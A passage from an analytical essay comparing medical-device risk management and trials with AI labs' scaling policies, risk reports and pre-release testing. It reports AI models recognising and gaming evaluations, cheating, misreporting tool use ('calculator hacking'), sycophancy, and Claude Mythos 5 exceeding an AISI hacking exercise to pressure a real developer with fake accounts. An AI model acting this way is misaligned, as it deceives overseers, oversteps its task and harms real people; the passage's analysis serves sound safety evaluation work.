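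- It could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- Organisations rely on it heavily enough, and give it enough access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, starting with AI research itself.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind built similar frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Models that reach the "high" level need safeguards before release, and those that reach the "critical" level also need them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and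 also addresses models that might undermine human control.

These thresholds describe what a model can do, while a device maker's criteria describe how much harm is likely once controls are in place, which is closer to what a patient cares about. The labs use capability thresholds because a capability test can give a warning before anybody has been hurt, whereas the rate of harm from biological attacks would be known much too late.

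### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Anthropic used to tie thresholds to fixed sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. It committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced this scheme in February 2026.

For each threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic's plans include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), searches for ways around them, and security measures against theft of the model. The industry recommendation is to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful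 developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

That argument may be right about the industry, but it changes what a threshold means. Under ISO 14971, a maker that can't reduce a risk enough, or show that the benefits outweigh it, has to abandon the device. It can't justify going ahead on the grounds that a rival's product is worse. It also has less need of this excuse, because the law applies to its rivals too. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and it says it remains free to pause in other cases.

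It is also hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic counts its automated research threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined this question with access to extensive unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. In a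 system card dated the day before the filing, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. A threshold that a forecast can trigger gives more time to prepare. But two careful people can disagree about whether such a threshold applies, and acceptance criteria are supposed to prevent that kind of disagreement. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up.

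### Who can change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the final six months.

Some changes made the policy clearer. Version 3.1 specified that "double the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity, according to Anthropic's dated list of revisions (2026). Others are harder to judge. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well be better, but a limit gives less assurance if the company changes it after missing it. Mowshowitz complained more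 broadly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Device makers also set their own criteria, but FDA inspectors can ask to see the file and the reasons for a change, and for many products the FDA reviews the risk analysis before the first sale. Anthropic publishes its changes, which device makers rarely do, but no regulator has to agree to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would go further than current law, including duties to assess risks and undergo testing and audits.

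### What a lab's risk report contains

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe how the company's models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about those dangers, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must approve it too.

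Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had become too good for the best tests to measure their progress.

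In the report, Anthropic also raised an earlier risk rating, though not above "low", after a safeguard failed. It had been releasing models with classifiers against biological weapons since May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations, which numbered about 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

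A device maker would recognise this as updating a risk file from field data, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But the failure was basic. Evidence that a classifier blocks dangerous requests doesn't show that it is switched on, which is why ISO 14971 requires makers to verify both that a safeguard is in place and that it works. A file that listed the safeguards on every route to the model might have exposed the gap much earlier.

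METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an outside assessment, covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It focused on one danger, that such agents might start operating outside the company's control.

### A few catastrophes or every foreseeable harm?

Anthropic said its first Risk Report, from February 2026, focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August edition did the same, and a commentary on that edition, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, says the report's threat models are not an exhaustive list. The invented dosing service could therefore seriously harm more than 180 people a year without appearing in such a report. Anthropic handles other harms through its usage policy and separate research, but its scaling policy doesn't require a file that links each harm to an estimate, a control and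 a residual risk.

People can disagree about which risks to include, even among catastrophic ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the August report left cyberattacks out of its main threat models. He understood the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough by themselves, but thought a lab has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic's own legislative proposal lists offensive cyber operations as one of its four risk categories.

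There are good reasons to study a few catastrophes in depth. A chart designed for injuries to individual patients is a poor guide to events that could kill millions, and a team that spent its time on thousands of minor hazards might miss a catastrophic one. It is also impossible to list every hazard of a model without a defined use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that such models can pose threats through their capabilities whatever their intended use, and a file built around one intended use could easily leave those threats out.

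These are reasons to add an analysis of catastrophes, but they don't justify leaving ordinary harms out of the file. A lab can't list every use, but it can see which uses are common, and a wrong medicine dose is easy to foresee. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Rismani and others in which hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices found hazards in machine learning systems, though the methods needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

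Kierans and colleagues also cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that organisations had overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while they complied with formal procedures. A device maker has the same problem if its risk file is long and neat but omits the hazard that worries its engineers.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

A critic could object that this method depends on probabilities that don't exist for the worst AI risks. The number of people who will try to make a weapon with a model is not a property of the model, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Risk is even harder to estimate for a model that acts strategically. If it can recognise a test and behave well until the test is over, a thousand good results may be little evidence of what it will do later. Anthropic accepts part of this objection and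 warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

The objection rules out a precise figure for P1, but a maker can manage risk without one. ISO 14971 allows estimates in words. Where a maker can't estimate a probability, it must still list the possible consequences and use them to decide on controls. ISO's companion guidance has separate passages on systematic faults and security vulnerabilities, neither of which occurs at a steady, measurable rate. IEC 62304 handles the same difficulty by having makers assume the failure occurs and assess its consequences.

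A lab can do the same. It can assume a skilled attacker will try to get past its safeguards, and measure how much work that takes. It can assume a model will try to cause harm, and ask whether monitoring and access limits would stop it. The remaining question is narrower and easier to test, although the answer still depends on how capable the attacker or model is.

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Each claim in the argument rests on evidence or on further claims. Nuclear and other high-risk industries already use safety cases, and Kierans and colleagues point to recent work on adapting them to AI.

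The misalignment section of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do a lot of harm without being noticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if certain kinds of misalignment did exist. The report then lists ways the argument could be wrong. For example, models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or recognise tests more often.

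This layout helps a critic see which evidence to challenge. The claim that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. The report rates the conclusion from each line as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that was good at hiding its aims could pass the tests, and if earlier models had also hidden theirs, the company's experience with them would be weaker evidence.

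Reviewers can also reject an argument without producing a probability of their own. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. A single risk score would have given the reviewers much less to examine.

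Safety cases still need an acceptance criterion, and "strong argument" is a loose one. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Current reviewers work under varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers said they didn't change their conclusions. For its November review, METR had much wider access and could disclose any redactions. METR did not have the power to stop a release under either arrangement.

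## Testing before release

A risk file contains many estimates, and before release most of the evidence for them has to come from tests. A device trial usually measures how well a product does one job for the people who will use it. AI labs mostly test for what a model could do or shouldn't do, and until recently those tests gave little evidence of how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

### A device trial from start to finish

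Programmers usually verify software by testing single units of code, then the units together, and finally the whole program against its design inputs. They can do much of this on stored data, without involving a patient. Validation has to involve the users and settings described in the intended use, which can mean a clinical trial for a new kind of diagnostic device.

IDx-DR went through a pivotal trial in 2017. The program looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. No specialist checks the pictures. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which helped persuade the FDA to authorize IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any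 field of medicine.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated IDx-DR after four hours of training. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of each patient's eyes with a different camera. Three experienced readers graded these images without seeing IDx-DR's results, and their majority vote served as the correct diagnosis.

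The program's maker, IDx, paid for the trial but had no access to the program during it. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient took part and did all the maintenance. It also kept the images and results from IDx until the data were final, and nobody analysed the results before then.

The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program clears. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of passing either test by luck. The team expected to need 149 people with the disease and 682 without. Partway through, a statistician who couldn't see any results started the planned recruitment of patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, so that enough participants would have the disease.

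| Measure | Had to rule out anything below | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals, and the estimates did exceed them. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial showed that sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above 85%. IDx-DR would have failed the rule for the imaginary sepsis program if the required sensitivity had been 85%.

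The main analysis covered 819 of the 900 participants. Forty of the others had no completed reference grading. Even if IDx-DR had been wrong about all forty, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a confidence interval still above 75%. The program rejected the photographs of another 33 participants as too poor, and ten of those participants had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the sensitivity to about 83%, although the clinic would have known that the test hadn't worked.

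An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the lower sensitivity in clinics to less skilled photographers, a more demanding reference standard and a less selected group of patients. A maker relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 in 100 people with the disease, but in clinics it probably missed closer to 13.

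In a later Dutch study of people with type 2 diabetes, specialists compared IDx-DR with two sets of grading criteria. Its sensitivity was 91% under one and 68% under the other, according to the 2025 review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. A sensitivity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows who decided which patients were ill and what criteria they used.

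The same review describes a Spanish before-and-after study of another retinal program, NaIA-RD, in over 42,000 patients. The study measured how well general practitioners screened with the program's help, and their sensitivity improved significantly. That is closer to what a clinic wants to know than the accuracy of the software alone, though a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes over the same period.

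### What labs test

Anthropic's current system card covers Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the card's coverage of biological threats, cyberattacks, safeguards and the risk of misalignment. The card also includes tests of the models as agents, for example against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the model. METR contributed a report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities.

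A model or system card mixes tests with different purposes. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous when someone tries hard to make it, so testers may give it tools and switch off its safeguards. A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the most the model can do. A behaviour evaluation puts the model in a situation and records what it does. Red-teamers try to make the model fail, and one success proves that the failure is possible.

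These tests don't have to resemble ordinary use, so their scores can mislead readers who take them as rates of misbehavior in ordinary use. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares these scores with how the models behaved after release. The table shows three of its comparisons for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

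| Type of answer | Unsafe answers to Challenging Prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |

On violent wrongdoing, the test score got worse while behaviour in real use improved. On non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had a perfect test score but gave about 11 bad answers per 100,000 in use. The test prompts are useful because a lab needs to know how a model handles hard cases, but a model with no failures in its system card can still fail in use.

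### Testing by outsiders

Labs also give some models to outside testers before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. AISI's testing can be more direct than the FDA's review of a device, because AISI runs its own tests on the model, while the FDA mostly reviews data that the device maker has produced.

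But AISI has no legal power to require a lab to submit a model. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI did test its successor, Mythos 5.2, before release. A medical device maker can't skip FDA review for a version that needs authorization.

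Testing can itself do harm. In July 2026 AISI set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Unlike the developer, every participant in the IDx-DR trial gave written consent, and a review board approved the study for each clinic.

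### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating, before a model is released, how often it will misbehave in normal use.

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer.
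3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real conversations and compares the result with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 but didn't replay all of them. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4's first weeks of use and served mainly to check the forecast for that model. The rest came in roughly equal parts from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample included only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API. The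 forecasts therefore don't cover uses such as a hospital's own application.

OpenAI made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, from hateful content to lying about tool use. It registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which were blind, but a lab deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March ones.

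#### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The 1.5 figure combines the GPT-5.4 forecasts with reconstructions for earlier models, which the researchers made after the outcomes existed.

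OpenAI also reports 92% accuracy (12 of 13 cases) in predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. All 13 cases involved disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half. Challenging Prompts was right in 7 of them. Only four of the cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast, and the simulation was right in all four. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts. Across all tracked categories, including misaligned behaviour such as deception, Williams and colleagues report 84% accuracy.

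Overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The two models were similar in many respects, but where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. A lab most needs to foresee these large changes, and an assumption of no change can never warn of them. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

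#### Calculator hacking

The audit succeeded on only one new problem, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues showed that the audit would have found this before release. The result is encouraging because this was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period, but it covers a single, fairly common behaviour and they obtained it with hindsight.

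The forecast for calculator hacking was also the least accurate for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been a better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real service, which they say they have since addressed. They estimate that with a perfect replay system the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Confirming that would require a forecast for a later model.

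#### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because an agent may edit files or send requests over a network, and its next step depends on the results. If OpenAI let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the damage it is meant to predict.

OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tools' replies to the model being tested. It tried this on about 120,000 records of coding agents working for its employees. When the simulator had little information, its replies were unconvincing. A third model, asked to pick the real record from a pair, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only network access. With these, the third model chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, close to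 the 50% expected from guessing.

In a forecast made with this set-up, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Replaying GPT-5.4's work gave rates of misaligned behaviour close to the real ones, which is good evidence that the simulated tools were realistic enough for that model. The old records are less useful for forecasting a new model that works in a very different way.

#### Could an outsider do this?

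Only the lab has its users' conversations. To test how well outsiders could forecast without them, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. The method is not accurate enough to settle a close question, but an outsider could use it to challenge a lab's forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten.

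### How many clean tests are enough?

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The calculation for the dosing chatbot's 300,000 clean answers shows why such rare failures are hard to rule out.

If a model fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* tests with no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

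| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 198 (the number of people with the disease in the IDx-DR analysis) | 1 in 66 |
| 819 (everyone in that analysis) | 1 in 273 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

To show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 200,000, a lab needs about 600,000 tests in which it never occurs. Running 200,000 tests isn't enough, because a failure with a rate of exactly 1 in 200,000 would not appear in them 37% of the time.

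The IDx-DR trial could be small because it tested whether the program caught at least three-quarters of cases. Even if the program had caught all 198 cases, the trial could not have ruled out a miss rate of 1 in 66. At the trial's pace of 900 people in seven months, enrolling 600,000 would take almost four hundred years. Device makers can't test rare failures this way either, which is one reason they rely so much on risk controls and monitoring after release.

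AI labs need more test cases than makers of medical software because they operate at a larger scale, as the dosing chatbot example shows. They can also afford more, since replaying a message costs far less than examining a patient.

In practice, 600,000 is a minimum. If one failure turns up, the lab needs about 950,000 tests in total to support the same claim. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the lab needs 1.2 million tests with no detected failures. The tests must also be independent, so a thousand rewordings of the same question count for much less than a thousand different questions.

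Compared with a device trial, OpenAI's testing is weakest in its grading. Expert readers provided a reference answer for each IDx-DR result, using better images than the program had. OpenAI's graders are models that read the same conversation as the candidate model. To detect some kinds of deception, they rely on signs of intent in the candidate model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may not show these signs.

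Failures that nobody anticipated must be even more common before a test will reveal them. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, about 700,000 real conversations were enough to rule out new kinds more common than roughly 1 in 35,000.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption may not hold if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

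Many tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Counting how often a model mentions a test can badly underestimate how often it recognises one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time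 in AISI's testing but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Anthropic also looked for test awareness inside the model. Its reviewers used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts from its behaviour tests. They judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card gives little or no idea of how the model's choices changed. The complaint is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell whether to trust the other results less, or by how much.

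#### Does awareness make models behave better?

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being evaluated, and less when they added such awareness. A small outside experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's drop is large enough to take seriously, although the experiment used a single task and peralice calls the result very tentative.

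OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a wrong one. For instance, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

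A model that believes nothing is real can also behave much worse. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it attacked were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its reasons for this were invalid. In reconstructions of the exercise, the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

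Because the error can go in either direction, a lab can't correct for it by lowering every score. Even experts may interpret the same data differently. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the hacking scenario because of improved training or awareness of being tested.

#### Why device trials don't have this problem

IDx-DR receives four photographs and returns an answer. The photographs don't show whether the patient is in a trial, and the program has no stake in the outcome or ability to reason about one, so the end of the trial can't itself make it perform worse. Its performance can still drop if the cameras or patients differ from those in the trial.

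The people in a trial, however, may behave differently because of it. Clinic staff who know their work will be checked may take more care with the camera, and a reader who has seen the program's answer may lean towards it. Trial designers have long dealt with this by using ordinary staff and hiding the program's results from the readers. AI labs have to hide the test from the AI model itself, and device validation has no established method for that.

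Replaying real conversations is probably the best way so far to keep a model from recognizing a test. But the evidence that models can't tell these replays from real use comes mainly from GPT-5.2, and later models may be better at it. The method also works only where real conversations exist. To test whether a model would sabotage the lab's safety research, a lab has to construct the opportunity, and the model may well suspect a test.

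### Which test supports which claim?

The maker of the imaginary dosing chatbot needs a different test for each claim it wants to make from the table, and even a good result leaves some questions unanswered.

| Claim | Suitable test | Still open after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| The dose calculator follows the pharmacist's table | Verification against every entry | Whether the model passes it the right weight |
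| Parents give the right dose after reading the answer | A prospective trial with parents | Rare errors, and kinds of users who weren't in the trial |
| Fewer than 1 in 200,000 answers contain a dangerous dose | Replay of 600,000 real dosing questions with no failures | New kinds of question, and errors that the grader misses |
| Nobody can trick the chatbot into recommending a lethal dose | Red-teaming | Attacks that nobody tried |
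| The underlying model couldn't help someone make a poison | Capability evaluation with the safeguards off | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out |
| The model behaves the same when it thinks nobody is testing it | Disguised tests, compared with monitored real use | Whether the model saw through the disguise |

Red-teaming and capability evaluations can't supply a failure rate, but they can find dangers too rare to appear in any replay. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably be missing from a sample of one million, but a skilled attacker might produce it in an afternoon. For this reason, OpenAI describes Deployment Simulation as an addition to these methods.

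A lab's usual tests provide the least support for the claim about parents. Deployment Simulation stops after a single answer, and a system card mostly reports what the model wrote or did. Neither shows what a parent does with medicine after reading the answer, just as replaying any number of records would not have shown how nurses responded to the sepsis alerts.

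## Deciding to release

After testing, a device company or AI lab has to decide whether the results are good enough for release. The device company prepares for that decision through a series of formal reviews, and for many products the regulator then makes its own decision, whereas an AI lab usually decides alone.

### Reviewers inside and outside a device company

A design review is a planned, documented examination of a design at a set stage. Under the FDA rule that applied until February 2026, each review had to include people from every function concerned with the stage under review, any specialists needed, and at least one person with no direct responsibility for that stage. In the imaginary sepsis program, the programmer who wrote the alert code could attend the review of that code but couldn't serve as its independent reviewer.

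The current rule takes its review requirements from ISO 13485, which still requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists but doesn't specify an independent reviewer. A manufacturer can keep an independent reviewer under its own procedures, and anyone judging a release should check whether it did.

Under the FDA's 1997 guidance on design controls, the review group should evaluate the design, decide what to do about each concern a reviewer raises, and see that someone makes any corrections. The group may decide that a concern is mistaken or too minor to act on, but it has to make that decision. The old rule gave the independent reviewer a place at the review but no veto. This reviewer usually works for the same company and knows its launch date.

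The FDA is independent of the company, but its staff don't sit in on design reviews, so they may never hear of a doubt that the maker considered and dismissed. They read the maker's submission and can ask for more data. If they find that a new device isn't substantially equivalent to its predicate, the maker can't sell it under that 510(k).

### Who decides at a lab

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. A board committee oversees this work, and OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports, and in some cases the board must agree.

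The labs built these arrangements mainly for catastrophic risks. An ordinary update to ChatGPT went through a lighter process, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as it stood that spring:

- Offline evaluations scored the new version on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Experienced model designers spent time talking to it. OpenAI calls these spot checks "vibe checks".
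- Safety evaluations looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and patterns of use with those of people on the old one.

A bad result in OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. The company was also developing tests for deception and for hallucination, where a model states false things as fact, but it used them more to track progress than to stop releases. It checked for severe risks, such as bioweapons, only in models that might be at the frontier, and it wrote system cards only for big launches. A new personality for an existing model could therefore reach all users without most of the scrutiny given to a new model.

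### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness several times since May 2024, and it rolled out another update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users complained it was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

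#### What changed in training

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and popularity with users. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

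The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two answers compete, and training favours the one with the higher weighted total.

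| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer wins once the weight of the main signal falls below two-thirds. Suppose the weight is 0.9 and two teams each propose a change that lowers it by 0.15. The honest answer still wins after either change alone, because the weight is 0.75. Together the changes lower the weight to 0.6 and the flattering answer wins, which testing them separately would not reveal.

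OpenAI tested the combined model, and the offline evaluations generally looked good. Users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy.

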